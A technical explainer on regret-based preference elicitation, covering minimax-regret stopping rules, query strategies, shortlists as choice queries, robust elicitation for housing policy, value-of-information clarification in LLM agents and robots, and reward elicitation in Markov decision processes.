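### What the stopping value guarantees

The recommended option falls short of the best one by at most the minimax regret, provided the user's true utility function is in U. Her expected loss is also at most this amount under any prior that gives probability only to functions in U. Boutilier and colleagues note that clients of automated purchasing systems have asked for this kind of assurance. They did not want to "leave money on the table", even when the odds of doing so were low.

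The figure is the most she could lose, not an estimate of what she will probably lose. After she says that she prefers A to B, choosing flat A loses her the full 1 only if w is exactly 0.5, and A is the best flat whenever w is above 0.6.

A low maximum regret also doesn't guarantee that she gets a good flat. Before the first question, the system would have recommended C, which is worth 6 to her whatever w is. Afterwards it recommends A, which might be worth only 5. Her maximum regret has fallen from 4 to 1, but her worst possible utility has also fallen, from 6 to 5. A tenant who needs a flat worth at least 6 therefore can't rely on the stopping value to get one.

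### Setting the tolerance from the cost of a question

The stopping value leaves out the time and effort she spent answering. Boutilier and colleagues suggest that a system could continue until the minimax regret is zero, or stop when further improvement isn't worth more interaction. They don't give a formula for the second rule, but the example shows that one has to include the time and effort of answering.

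Suppose each question lowers the tenant's utility by c. If the system recommends C immediately, its maximum regret is 4. If it asks her to compare A with B and then stops, its maximum regret plus the utility lost to questions is 1 + c. If it asks both questions, that total is 2c. The first question is therefore worth asking if c is below 3, and the second if c is below 1.

A sensible minimum for τ is c, because a question adds c to her loss and can't remove more regret than there is. But setting τ equal to c can lead to too many questions. If both are 3.5, the initial regret of 4 is above the tolerance, so the system asks her to compare A with B. The question adds 3.5 to her loss and is only guaranteed to remove 3, so her maximum total loss rises from 4 to 4.5.

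A system that weighs the burden of each question against the guaranteed reduction in minimax regret can make the opposite mistake and stop too soon. In a large problem, one answer may leave minimax regret unchanged but make the next answer useful, and a system that looks only one question ahead will miss this. Planning the whole series of questions would avoid both mistakes, but Boutilier and colleagues say this would take too much computation.

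Questions also differ in how hard they are to answer. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* suggests scaling each question's estimated benefit by a factor that penalises the harder kinds. Its experiments don't use explicit penalties, although some restrict the system to the easiest questions.

### The current-solution strategy

The loop doesn't specify which question to ask. A system with a prior could look for the question with the highest EVOI. Boutilier and colleagues instead use their current-solution strategy, which is based on only the option the system would recommend now and the witness, the alternative that gives that option its maximum regret.

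With bound questions, the system considers the utility parameters that contribute to either the recommended option or the witness. It picks the parameter with the widest gap between its upper and lower bounds and asks whether the true value is above the midpoint. If the answer raises a lower bound for the recommended option or lowers an upper bound for the witness, the pairwise regret between them falls, and the minimax regret usually does too. The opposite answer leaves that pairwise regret unchanged but may reduce the minimax regret.

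With comparison questions, the strategy is to ask the user which of the two options she prefers. Boutilier and colleagues expected this version to work well but did not test it. In the flat example, once the tenant has said that she prefers A to B, the system would recommend A and the witness is C, so the current-solution question is whether she prefers A or C.

The strategy would have begun differently, though. At the start, the system recommends C, and A and B are equally good witnesses. Suppose it picks A and asks her to compare C with A. If she prefers A, the minimax regret drops to 0 after one question. If she prefers C, w is at most 0.6, and the system recommends B with a maximum regret of 2.

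The better first question depends on the tolerance, τ. If τ is 1.5, the system can always stop after comparing A with B, but it sometimes needs a second question after comparing A with C. If τ is 0.5, it always needs a second question after comparing A with B, but it can sometimes stop after comparing A with C.

Boutilier and colleagues also describe a strategy with a stronger guarantee, called halve largest gap. It asks about the midpoint of whichever parameter has the widest gap anywhere in the model. If there are n parameters and the initial gaps allow a regret of at most m, the minimax regret is no more than ε after

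n · log₂(m/ε)

questions. That is a slow guarantee for a model with 150 parameters, since each halving of the bound can take 150 questions. The strategy also asks about combinations of features that no available product has.

### Finding the minimax option among billions

The car-rental problem that Boutilier and colleagues studied has 26 features and about 62 billion configurations. Computing pairwise regret for all of them is infeasible, so they rely on two simplifications.

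The paper assumes that utility is a sum of terms, each depending on a few features. In its house-buying problem, for example, one term might cover the yard, the fence and the pool, because a pool is only wanted with a large yard and a fence. When the system knows separate upper and lower bounds for each term, pairwise regret is easy to add up. A term on which x and y differ contributes, in the worst case, y's upper bound minus x's lower bound, and a term on which they agree contributes nothing. Answers to comparison questions tie several terms together, so the calculation needs a more complicated program.

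The other simplification is constraint generation. The system keeps a short list of alternatives that the adversary may use, and extends it only when necessary:

1. Find the option with the smallest maximum regret against the alternatives on the list. The true minimax regret can't be lower than this figure, because the adversary might do better with the full menu.
2. Search the full menu for the alternative that gives this option the most regret. The true minimax regret can't be higher than this second figure, because the system could always recommend the option.
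3. If the two figures are equal, stop. Otherwise add the new alternative to the list and repeat.

In the example of the three flats, before any question is asked, the list starts with only A. A has no regret against itself, so the lower figure is 0. On the full menu, B gives A a regret of 10, so B goes on the list. Against A and B, the best choice is C, with a maximum regret of 4. No flat on the full menu gives C a higher regret, so the calculation ends without adding C to the list.

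In the worst case the list could grow to include every alternative, but in practice it stayed short. Boutilier and colleagues needed 63 alternatives for the car-rental problem, which took 15 seconds on a 3.0 GHz PC. For the house-buying problem, which has about 48 million configurations, they needed seven alternatives and half a second. The system can also reuse the list after each answer. If the system runs out of time, it still has a lower and an upper bound on the minimax regret, and it can safely stop asking when the upper bound is below the tolerance.

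### Experiments with simulated and real users

The main tests of the loop appeared in 2005 in *Regret-based Utility Elicitation in Constraint-based Decision Problems*, a conference paper by Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues. The 2006 article reports the same experiments in more detail, so it does not independently confirm the results. For each problem, the researchers averaged the results of 45 trials. In each trial, they drew a random utility function from within the initial bounds and used it to answer every question accurately.

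| Problem | Minimax regret at the start | Later minimax regret | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car rental | About 18% of the best option's utility | Under 2% after 80 questions, almost zero within 160 | 83 seconds |
| House buying | 40% | Under 5% after about 120 questions | 14 seconds |

These figures are for the current-solution strategy. Limiting the calculation to five seconds per question did not noticeably change how quickly regret fell. On small problems, the strategy did nearly as well as a much slower method that computed the average effect of every midpoint question before choosing one. The halve-largest-gap strategy did much worse in the car-rental problem, despite its guarantee.

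A faster strategy, called optimistic-pessimistic, did almost as well as the current-solution strategy while taking a tenth of a second per question. It asks about the option with the highest possible utility and the option with the highest guaranteed utility. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from asking about options that could plausibly be best, and the exact witness may matter less.

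The car-rental figures also give a rough idea of when another question is worth the user's effort. Suppose the best car is worth $500 to the user. The minimax regret starts at $90 and drops below $10 after 80 questions, or by about a dollar per question. The next 80 questions can remove less than 13 cents each. Few people would answer another 80 questions about a hire car for so little, and Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge that 160 questions may be too many for ordinary consumer choices, though they consider the number reasonable when the stakes are high. These reductions are also in the worst-case bound, so the user's actual loss from stopping early could be much smaller.

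*Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* reports faster progress on a different model of the car-rental problem. With most strategies, including some limited to questions about a few features at a time, average minimax regret over 20 simulated users fell from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions. Simple comparisons were very effective for about the first ten questions. Regret could reach zero only with strategies that also included questions about complete cars, so a strict tolerance may require both more questions and harder ones.

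Simulated users never misunderstand a gamble or lose patience. *Assessing regret-based preference elicitation with the UTPREF recommendation system* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2010) tested the method with 40 people, who searched for student rental housing using a system that recommends by minimax regret. The study examined how effective the system was and whether users understood and accepted the criterion. Their understanding matters for the stopping rule because a user who doesn't understand the guarantee can't say what worst-case loss she would accept.

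### Setting all the questions in advance

The loop chooses each question after hearing the previous answer. This is impossible with a paper questionnaire, or in a study that has to put the same questions to everyone. Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, study both arrangements, using comparisons between two items. They choose the questions according to how good the final recommendation will be under the least helpful answers. For a list Q of questions set in advance, with answers s, the regret version of the problem is

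min over Q of [max over s of MMR(U(Q, s))]

where U(Q, s) is the feasible set that remains after the answers.

The three flats show why the arrangement matters. If the system may ask only one question, comparing A with B is best, because it leaves a regret of at most 1. But that comparison is a poor choice for a list of two questions. If the list pairs it with A against C, and the tenant prefers both B and C to A, the system learns nothing new from the second answer and a regret of 1 may remain. The best pair is A against C and B against C, which always brings the regret to 0. A system that can adapt may still begin with A against B, because it can then compare C with whichever flat she preferred.

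Vayanos and colleagues also consider maximin as the aim. They prove that no list of questions, however long, can raise the worst-case utility when the menu is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two available options is also available.

Suppose flat C is unavailable and the system can choose between A and B by flipping a coin. A fair coin has an expected utility of 5 whatever w is. If the tenant says that she prefers A, the worst case is w = 0.5, where both flats are worth 5. The maximin value is 5 before and after she answers, so a system that uses maximin has no reason to ask. A system that uses minimax regret does have a reason, because the coin has a maximum regret of 5 and her answer reduces it to 0. Vayanos and colleagues point out that their proof relies on a property of worst-case utility that regret lacks.

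When the options on a menu cannot be mixed, questions help under either aim. Vayanos and colleagues measured worst-case utility on a scale where 0 is the value with no questions and 1 is the value with full knowledge of the user's preferences. In their simulations, one well-chosen question raised worst-case utility to 0.62 and ten set in advance raised it to 0.78, compared with 0.25 and 0.56 for random questions. Ten adaptive questions raised it to 0.91, but this figure is not strictly comparable because it is the worst result among 50 simulated users, while the figures for questions set in advance cover every possible series of answers.

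The adaptive method is myopic, since the system picks each question as if it were the last. When it picked questions to reduce regret, its average worst-case regret was 0.38 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.58 for the best of four published methods and 0.77 for random questions.

Choosing questions for minimax regret instead of maximin made a moderate difference to the results. On one synthetic dataset, it lowered worst-case regret from 0.58 to 0.53 but also lowered worst-case utility from 0.84 to 0.75.

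### Choosing a policy for scarce housing

Vayanos and colleagues developed the method with the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority in mind. More than 66,000 people in Los Angeles were homeless on any given night, and 22,769 housing units had become available over the previous year. Officials must weigh how many people stay housed against fairness between groups. They told the researchers that making these value judgements was a recurring difficulty. Comparing two policies is much easier for them than stating a complete set of preferences.

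To test the method, Vayanos and colleagues generated 25 candidate policies. Each is a short decision tree that assigns people to long-term supported housing, short-term rental help or services without housing. They described each policy with 17 attributes. One measures how many people would still be housed after a year, two measure how simple the policy is, and the other 14 concern fairness by race, gender and age. They estimated the outcomes from the records of 22,165 single adults in 16 areas.

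The officials who answered the questions were simulated, with random weights on the 17 attributes. When the questions were set in advance, one well-chosen question guaranteed a lower regret than ten random ones typically did. With adaptive questions and consistent answers, the system always recommended the best of the 25 policies after seven questions. When Vayanos and colleagues let the answers contradict the weights slightly, it recommended a policy ranked sixth or better. Seven comparisons is a realistic number to ask of a busy official. The 80 or more in the car-rental experiment are much less realistic, though that problem was also far larger. Vayanos and colleagues planned to try the method with the authority's own policy-makers.

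In this setting, the stopping value would measure how far a policy could fall short of the best candidate by the officials' own priorities, but it would not reflect mistakes in the estimated outcomes. Those estimates assume that the records contain everything that affected both which kind of help people received and how they fared, and asking officials about their priorities can't test that assumption.

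## Choosing the question: expected value against worst case

The current-solution strategy doesn't consider how each possible answer would affect the system's position. Viappiani and Boutilier analyse two measures that do consider this, one for a system with a prior and one for a system with only a feasible set. They apply both to choice queries, which show the user k options and ask which she prefers. For example, asking her to choose between two flats is a choice query with k = 2.

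### Scoring a question

A system with a prior P can score a question q by its expected posterior utility (EPU), which is the first term of the EVOI formula:

EPU(q) = sum over r of P(r | q) · V(Pᵣ)

A question's EPU is the average value of the best recommendation after the answer. Its EVOI is the EPU minus V(P), which is the same for every question, so the question with the highest EPU also has the highest EVOI.

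A system with a feasible set U has no probabilities to average with, so it looks at the least helpful answer. If Uᵣ is the set that remains after response r, the worst-case regret (WR) of the question is

WR(q) = max over r of MMR(Uᵣ)

A low figure is good. The difference MMR(U) − WR(q) is the reduction in minimax regret that the question guarantees.

The tenant is choosing between flats A, B and C, which are worth 10w, 10(1 − w) and 6 to her. If the system has a uniform prior on w, A and B each have an expected utility of 5, so without asking it would recommend C. If it asks her to compare A with B, it can recommend the one she prefers, which will be worth 7.5 on average, so the EVOI of the question is 7.5 − 6 = 1.5.

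If the system asks her to compare A with C, she prefers A with probability 0.4, and A is then worth 8 on average. If she prefers C, w is below 0.6 and the system should recommend B, which is worth 7 on average. The EPU is 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 7 = 7.4 and the EVOI is 1.4. The worst-case regret is 1 for comparing A with B and 2 for comparing A with C, so the system asks about A and B under either rule.

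### The value of a shortlist

The system could also offer the two flats as a shortlist and let the tenant take the one she likes better. If she chooses accurately, a Bayesian system values a shortlist S by its expected utility of selection (EUS):

EUS(S) = sum over u of P(u) · [max over x in S of u(x)]

A system that minimises regret uses the setwise maximum regret (SMR), which is the most she could lose by having to choose from S instead of the whole menu M:

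SMR(S, U) = max over u in U of {[max over y in M of u(y)] − [max over x in S of u(x)]}

| Pair | EUS as a shortlist | EPU as a question | SMR as a shortlist | WR as a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 7.5 | 7.5 | 1 | 1 |
| A and C | 6.8 | 7.4 | 4 | 2 |
| B and C | 6.8 | 7.4 | 4 | 2 |

The best shortlist leaves out C, although C is the best single recommendation under both rules. C is a compromise, which helps when the system has to guess what the tenant prefers, but a tenant who chooses for herself does better with two flats that suit different preferences.

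The same thing happens in Viappiani and Boutilier's example with five items and one unknown weight. The item with the lowest maximum regret, 0.5, is not the best item for any user. The best pair excludes it and has a setwise maximum regret of 0.07. The best set of three lowers this to 0.047, and the best set of four lowers it to 0. Many recommenders list the k options with the highest individual scores, but such a list can be poor because its items may all suit the same kind of user.

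### Why the best shortlist is also the best question

The central theorem of *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2011) is that, for a single step, the best shortlist of size k is also a best choice query of size k. The system therefore doesn't have to choose between showing options the user will like and showing options that reveal something about her. This holds under both expected utility and minimax regret.

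The proof starts from the fact that a set of items is at least as valuable when used as a question as when used as a shortlist. After the user picks an item, the system can always recommend that item, and it may be able to recommend a better one. So EPU(S) is at least EUS(S), and WR(S) is at most SMR(S, U).

The next step, which Viappiani and Boutilier call query iteration, turns any question into a shortlist. It replaces each item in S with the item the system would recommend if the user picked the original, producing a new set T(S). For the question "A or C?", the system would recommend A if the user picked A and B if she picked C, so T({A, C}) is {A, B}.

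The new set is at least as good a shortlist as the old set was a question:

EUS(T(S)) ≥ EPU(S) and SMR(T(S), U) ≤ WR(S)

This is because the two procedures give the tenant access to the same items. When S is used as a question, the system picks one of them for her based on her answer, whereas when T(S) is used as a shortlist, she picks for herself and can't do worse. In the example, {A, B} has an EUS of 7.5 and an SMR of 1, while the original question has an EPU of 7.4 and a WR of 2.

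Let S* be the best shortlist, and suppose some other set S′ were a better question. Then EUS(T(S′)) ≥ EPU(S′) > EPU(S*) ≥ EUS(S*), so T(S′) would be a better shortlist than S*, contradicting the choice of S*. The argument for regret is the same with the inequalities reversed.

A shopping site can therefore show one set of products as both a question and a shortlist, and let the customer decide when to stop. But a best question may be a mediocre shortlist. Viappiani and Boutilier give a case with three types of laptop buyer in which several pairs tie as the best question but only one is the best shortlist.

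They also conclude that a choice query gains nothing from including a product that doesn't exist, because query iteration would replace it with a real one at no loss. The argument depends only on how many answers a question has, so no yes-or-no question, including the bound questions in the car-rental experiments, can beat the best comparison of two real options by these measures. A yes-or-no question might still be easier to answer, which neither measure reflects.

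The theorem assumes accurate answers. In the Bayesian version, it still holds at least approximately when answers contain some kinds of error, but the regret version does not directly account for such errors.

### When the two rules ask different questions

With a uniform prior, the two measures often agree on the ranking of questions as well as on the best one. Viappiani and Boutilier calculate the EVOI and worst-case regret of all ten possible pairs in the five-item example. The order is the same under both measures, except that worst-case regret leaves some pairs tied. The best question is the same even though the two rules would lead to different recommendations if no question were asked.

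A more informative prior can break this agreement. Suppose records of similar tenants make the system confident that w is above 0.5, with probability still spread evenly within each half of the range. The records don't rule out any value of w, so the feasible set still runs from 0 to 1.

| Probability that w is above 0.5 | EVOI of "A or B?" | EVOI of "A or C?" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.40 |
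| 90% | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 99% | 0.05 | 0.13 |

At 99 per cent, the Bayesian system expects her to prefer A to B, so asking about that pair would rarely change its recommendation. It is less sure whether she prefers A to C, so it asks about that instead. It switches questions at 15/16, or about 94 per cent. The regret-minimising system keeps asking about A and B at every probability in the table, because the worst-case regrets are still 1 and 2.

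At 99 per cent, the Bayesian question is better by about 0.08 on average. But if the tenant answers "C", the Bayesian system recommends C, and she loses 4 if w is really 0. If it had asked about A and B and recommended whichever she preferred, she could have lost at most 1.

### Looking only one step ahead

Both measures are myopic, so they can lead a system to ask the wrong question first. If the prior is again uniform and each question lowers the tenant's utility by 0.1, comparing A with B and then stopping is worth 7.5 − 0.1 = 7.4. A second question would add 0.1 on average but lose 0.1 for being asked, so it would bring no net gain.

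A better plan starts with A against C, the question with the lower EVOI. If she prefers A, the system stops. If she prefers C, it asks her to compare B with C. This always finds her best flat, worth 7.6 on average, and takes 1.6 questions on average. Its net value is 7.6 − 0.16 = 7.44. The advantage is small here, but a system that chooses questions by one-step EVOI would miss it.

Worst-case regret can also undervalue a useful question. Suppose the only question available is whether w is above 0.9. If the tenant says yes, flat A is certainly the best and regret falls to 0. If she says no, w could still be 0, so C is still the minimax choice and its maximum regret is still 4. The measure depends only on the answer "no", so it gives the question no value, even though the question's EVOI is 0.35 with a uniform prior.

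Sometimes every comparison gets a score of zero. For example, three other flats might each be near a different school, and a parent might value the flat near her child's school at 10 and the others at 0. The system doesn't know which school the child attends, so every flat has a maximum regret of 10. It asks her to compare the north flat with the south flat. If the child's school is in the east, she is indifferent and might give either answer. So if she says "north", the school could be in the north or the east, and every flat still has a maximum regret of 10.

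The same is true of any other pair, so a system that looks only one step ahead calculates no benefit from asking. But if she has answered "north", comparing the north flat with the east flat identifies the right one. Two questions always reduce the regret from 10 to 0. A Bayesian system that considers the three schools equally likely does assign value to the first comparison, because it raises the system's chance of recommending the right flat from one third to two thirds, an EVOI of about 3.3.

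One remedy is to show the parent all three flats at once, which brings the worst-case regret to 0 in a single question. Another is to use a fallback when all the scores are equal. Viappiani and Boutilier use the setwise chain of adversaries, which starts with the current minimax recommendation and repeatedly adds the option that the user might most regret not having in the set. With two options, this is the same as the current-solution strategy. They note that a system using maximin often needs a fallback too, because in many cases no single choice query can raise the worst-case utility.

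### Computation times and simulations

The theorem makes good questions much faster to find. To score a question by EPU, a system must update its prior for each possible answer and then search the whole menu for the best recommendation. To score a shortlist by EUS, it only has to value the items on the shortlist. Viappiani and Boutilier report these times for two datasets:

| Bayesian method | 187 items | 506 items |
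|---|---|---|
| Score every set as a question | 1,815 seconds | 2 weeks |
| Score every set as a shortlist | 405 seconds | 2 days |
| Build a shortlist one item at a time | 1.02 seconds | 0.93 seconds |
| Query iteration | 0.15 seconds | 0.05 seconds |

One way to build a shortlist is to add one item at a time, always choosing the item that raises EUS most. If answers are accurate, this achieves at least 75 per cent of the best possible EUS for a pair and at least 63 per cent for a set of any size. Query iteration starts with some set S and keeps replacing it with T(S) until the set's value stops improving. Its guarantees are weaker because it can settle on a set that isn't the best.

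In the later article, finding the best pair for the regret version took 38 seconds with the 187 items and 277 seconds with the 506, while query iteration took 2 to 3 seconds. The Bayesian methods were faster still, but their times exclude updating the prior. In the simulations, the system had to draw new samples from its updated distribution every few questions, which took 30 to 60 seconds each time.

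The 187 items were real student rentals, and Viappiani and Boutilier simulated users who had random utility functions and answered accurately. When the regret-based system showed three flats at a time, it found the user's best flat after about 25 questions on average. It needed about 35 to bring minimax regret to zero, so for roughly ten questions it recommended the right flat but could not yet prove it was the best. With five flats at a time, the figures were about 10 and 20 questions. For the first 35 questions, showing the three flats with the lowest individual regrets was no better than showing three at random.

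The Bayesian system found the best flat after about 10 to 15 questions while showing only two flats at a time, compared with 25 questions when showing three. But Viappiani and Boutilier had given the system the exact distribution from which they drew the users, so the result shows how useful a correct prior is, not how the system would perform with a prior estimated from other people or guessed.

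The simulations also show the limits of looking only one step ahead. On a synthetic dataset of 81 items, the system that always asked the question with the lowest worst-case regret did well for about 20 questions and then fell behind query iteration. Viappiani and Boutilier suspect that many sets had equal scores, which made it hard to tell the more informative questions from the rest.

### Recent experiments with language models and robots

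Most recent work on choosing questions uses probabilities. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests a rule that uses the expected value of information (EVOI) in agents based on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agent lists possible user intentions and assigns probabilities to them. It estimates the EVOI of each candidate question by predicting the possible answers and how each would change those probabilities. It then subtracts a penalty for asking and picks the question with the highest result. If no question's EVOI exceeds its penalty, the agent acts instead.

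The tests covered guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. The EVOI rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In one test, identifying an animal was worth 1 unit and diagnosing a disease was worth 10. With a small penalty per question, the EVOI agent achieved a utility of 14.14, while the best version of an agent that asked until its confidence passed a fixed threshold achieved 11.49. EVOI should help in cases like this because a confidence threshold ignores the difference in stakes.

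*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) reports a large improvement in household task planning. Its assistant, REVOIR, satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the user's preferences, while a model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about six points better than an assistant that always asked. In both studies, however, language models estimated the probabilities, and in REVOIR's tests a language model also played the user, so the results give little evidence about whether those probabilities would be accurate for real people.

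REVOIR also counts the information a system could gain by acting. If the user can easily correct a wrong answer, her correction reveals her preferences much as her reply to a question would. In a question-answering test that allowed corrections, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that asking first often had no advantage. A system that compares asking only with irreversible action would therefore ask too often when corrections are easy.

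Both studies distinguish EVOI from information gain, a common measure of how much an answer reduces uncertainty about the user. In the flats example, once the system knows that w is at least 0.6, flat A is the best whatever the exact value, so minimax regret is zero. Asking whether w is above 0.8 would still have a high information gain, because it would halve the range of possible values, but its EVOI would be zero.

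*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) describes a serious failure of this kind. The paper's system learns by asking an expert to demonstrate a task from a chosen starting point. An earlier method chose starting points where the expert's actions were hardest to predict. In a simulated grid, one square was a "jail" that the agent could not leave. Every action there was equally good, so the expert's choices were unpredictable, and the method could keep asking about that square forever without learning anything.

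Bajgar and colleagues' alternative aims for a policy whose regret is below a chosen limit with high probability. This is less cautious than minimax regret, which would require the limit to hold for every reward function in the feasible set, but it gives more protection than aiming for a good average. The system requests the demonstration expected to reveal most about whether its current actions are correct, nearly correct or seriously wrong. They tested this method only in small simulated grids.

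Information gain can still work well if the prior directs it to the right uncertainty. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, studied a robot arm that learns from demonstrations and then asks a person to choose between two movements. Someone showing it how to carry a cup of coffee might keep the cup away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to people. A standard system may become confident about how much both distances matter, then use its early questions to correct its mistake about people.

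Merker and colleagues gave the robot a prior that stayed confident about the well-taught features but was uninformative about the neglected ones. The robot then asked mostly about what the demonstrations had left out. In simulation, this beat the standard method by up to 30.8 per cent when the robot could ask only a few questions, and it also helped in a study with real users. The improvement came from removing unjustified confidence, which is also what makes the 99 per cent prior in the flat example risky.

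There seems to be no comparable published study in which a language model chooses its questions by minimax regret. The calculation would be easy to add to these agents, which already list possible intentions and score each action against them. They would take maxima instead of averages. The difficulty is probably in deciding which intentions to list, since a single far-fetched one could determine the maximum regret.

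## Unknown reward functions in sequential tasks

A household robot, or a program that manages a data centre, makes a long series of choices, each of which affects what it can do next. In a Markov decision process (MDP), a reward function r(s, a) represents the user's preferences by giving the immediate benefit of taking action a in state s. Regan and Boutilier argue that this function is especially hard to specify. A system can learn how its actions change the world by watching what happens, but it can rarely observe rewards directly, and they vary from user to user. There may also be hundreds of rewards to specify, because every combination of state and action has its own.

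In their approach, the system knows only an upper and a lower bound on each reward. It finds a policy that is safe given those bounds, then asks about the few rewards that could make that policy a bad choice.

### Describing a policy by what it does

The system needs to know how much each policy is worth under each possible reward function. Regan and Boutilier describe a policy by its visitation frequencies. The frequency f(s, a) is the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits counting for less. If the discount factor is γ, a number below 1, a visit after t steps counts as γ to the power t. The value of the policy is then a weighted sum:

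r · f = sum over s and a of r(s, a) · f(s, a)

This has the same form as the tenant's utility for a flat, with the frequencies as the features and the rewards as the weights. It also makes a good policy easier to find, because value is linear in the frequencies but not in the policy's action probabilities. The system recovers the policy from its frequencies by dividing f(s, a) by the total frequency of state s.

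Let F be the set of frequencies that some policy can achieve, and let U be the feasible set of reward functions. Regret, maximum regret and minimax regret become

R(f, r) = [max over g in F of r · g] − r · f

MR(f, U) = max over r in U of R(f, r)

MMR(U) = min over f in F of MR(f, U)

After the system commits to a policy f, the adversary picks both a reward function r and a rival policy g. The system's loss is the difference in reward between the two policies, r · g − r · f.

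Suppose a household robot does one chore a day for two days. Cleaning the kitchen is worth 5 to its owner. Tidying the study is worth w, which could be anything from 0 to 10. Over such a short task we can ignore discounting, so the frequencies are the number of days the robot spends on each chore.

| Plan | Value if w = 0 | Value if w = 10 | Regret if w = 0 | Regret if w = 10 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
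| Clean twice | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Tidy twice | 0 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| One of each | 5 | 15 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The minimax-regret plan is to do one of each. It is the best plan only when w is exactly 5, but it can't fall short of the best plan by more than 5.

### Finding the minimax policy

The table leaves out the values of w between 0 and 10 because a plan's regret is always highest at one of the two extremes. Similarly, in larger problems the adversary only has to consider the corners of the feasible set, but there can be a great many of them. With 50 rewards, each lying independently between two bounds, there are 2 to the power 50 corners, or about 1,100 trillion.

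Regan and Boutilier use constraint generation, as in the car-rental problem, to avoid listing every pair of a reward function and a rival policy. The master problem finds the policy with the smallest maximum regret against the pairs listed so far. The subproblem then searches the whole feasible set for the most violated constraint, which is the pair that gives this policy the most regret, and adds that pair to the list. The two steps alternate until they give the same maximum regret.

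For the robot, suppose the list starts with one pair, w = 0 and the rival plan of cleaning twice. Solving the master problem gives cleaning twice, with a regret of 0. Solving the subproblem shows that tidying twice at w = 10 would beat this plan by 10, so that pair goes on the list. The master problem's solution is now cleaning once and tidying once, with a regret of 5. No pair gives this plan a regret above 5, so the calculation ends.

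The master problem is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly even for large tasks. The subproblem is much harder because it needs a yes-or-no variable for every state-action pair to describe the rival policy. Regan and Boutilier could solve it exactly only for small MDPs. For larger ones they let the variables take fractional values, which was far faster and gave an average error in minimax regret of well under 10 per cent.

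The approximation can miss the worst pair, so it gives only a lower bound on the true minimax regret. A system that stops asking when this bound drops below its tolerance may stop too soon.

### Why regret does not split up by time step

Under maximin, a system can often solve a sequential problem by working backwards from the last step and assuming the worst at each step. In the robot example, the worst case for tidying is w = 0 on either day, and cleaning is worth 5 whatever w is, so the worst case for the whole plan is the sum of the worst cases for the two days.

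The value of w that maximizes regret depends on the whole plan. On a day when the robot tidies, the adversary would set w to 0, so that the robot should have cleaned. On a day when it cleans, the adversary would set w to 10. If the robot does one of each, the adversary must choose a single value for both days, and the maximum regret is 5.

A program that calculates each day's regret separately and adds the results would misjudge the plan to spend one day tidying and one day cleaning. It counts a regret of 5 for each day, as if the owner's preferences changed overnight. Every plan then appears to have a maximum regret of 10, so the program has no reason to prefer one day of each. It might also ask a question that isn't worth asking. If asking what the owner wants carries a penalty of 7, it seems worthwhile to remove a regret of 10, but not a regret of 5.

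Regan and Boutilier say they don't work backwards through time because that would let the adversary set rewards separately at each stage, making it too powerful. Their programs restrict the adversary to one reward function for the whole task.

### What the questions achieved

The experiments use bound questions, such as whether r(s, a) is at least b. The current-solution strategy again focuses on the recommended policy and its rival, but now also considers how often each policy would collect a reward. The system multiplies the gap between each reward's bounds by the larger of the two policies' frequencies, f(s, a) and g(s, a), and asks about the reward with the highest product. If neither policy ever collects a particular reward, the system doesn't need to ask about it.

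Regan and Boutilier tested this on 20 randomly generated MDPs and on a computer management task, in which a program divides three units of computing resources between two servers as client demand changes. The reward depends on how useful an allocation is to each server. A server needs heavy optimisation and simulation to work that out, so answering each question takes a lot of computation.

| | Random tasks (average of 20) | Computing task |
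|---|---|---|
| States and actions | 10 and 5 | 90 and 10 |
| Reward parameters | 50 | 900 |
| Questions asked | Fewer than 100 to reach zero regret | About 200 to reach almost zero regret |
| What the system still didn't know | 67.8% of the original uncertainty remained | It had asked about only 12% of the parameters |

For the random tasks, uncertainty was measured as the sum of the gaps between the upper and lower bounds on the rewards. More than two thirds of that uncertainty remained when the system could prove that its policy was optimal. It had asked nothing about most of the rewards and up to eight questions about a few important ones. On average, it had found a near-optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions and needed the rest to prove that the policy was good.

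The halve-largest-gap strategy, which is to ask about whichever reward is most uncertain, revealed more about the user's rewards, reducing the remaining uncertainty to 15.6 per cent. But regret fell more slowly because the answers were less useful for deciding what to do.

In the computing task, the regret-based system asked about an average of 106.5 of the 900 parameters. A system that used the same current-solution strategy to choose questions, but computed its policies by maximin, asked about just over 68 per cent of the parameters. The maximin policies also had higher regret. In the random tasks, the regret-based system had a better worst-case value than the maximin systems, except at the beginning. This is surprising, because maximin is designed to maximize worst-case value. Regan and Boutilier explain that the regret-based system asked more informative questions, so it soon had less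 uncertainty about the rewards that mattered.

The 12 per cent figure is less impressive than it sounds, because each server's utility depends only on its own allocation and demand. With four possible allocations and three levels of demand, there are only 24 utilities across the two servers. A system that asked about those directly might have needed far fewer questions than one that asked about combinations of state and action.

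### What error-free answers leave out

Regan and Boutilier used simulated, error-free answers, as in the car-rental experiments, so their results don't show whether people could answer the questions or what effect a wrong answer would have.

A wrong answer is dangerous because the system deletes every reward function that conflicts with it. Suppose the owner values tidying at 9, but she misreads the question and says that it's worth less than 5. The robot then cleans on both days and calculates a minimax regret of 0, but she loses 8. Regan and Boutilier left noisy answers to future work.

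People may also confuse immediate reward with long-term value. If someone asks the owner how good it is for the robot to be next to its charger, she may give a high figure because charging will let it do more chores later. The MDP already counts the benefit of those chores, so using her figure would count it twice. Regan and Boutilier acknowledge this problem and say that their model doesn't address it. They suggest it would be better to ask people to compare policies, or summaries of what happens under each.

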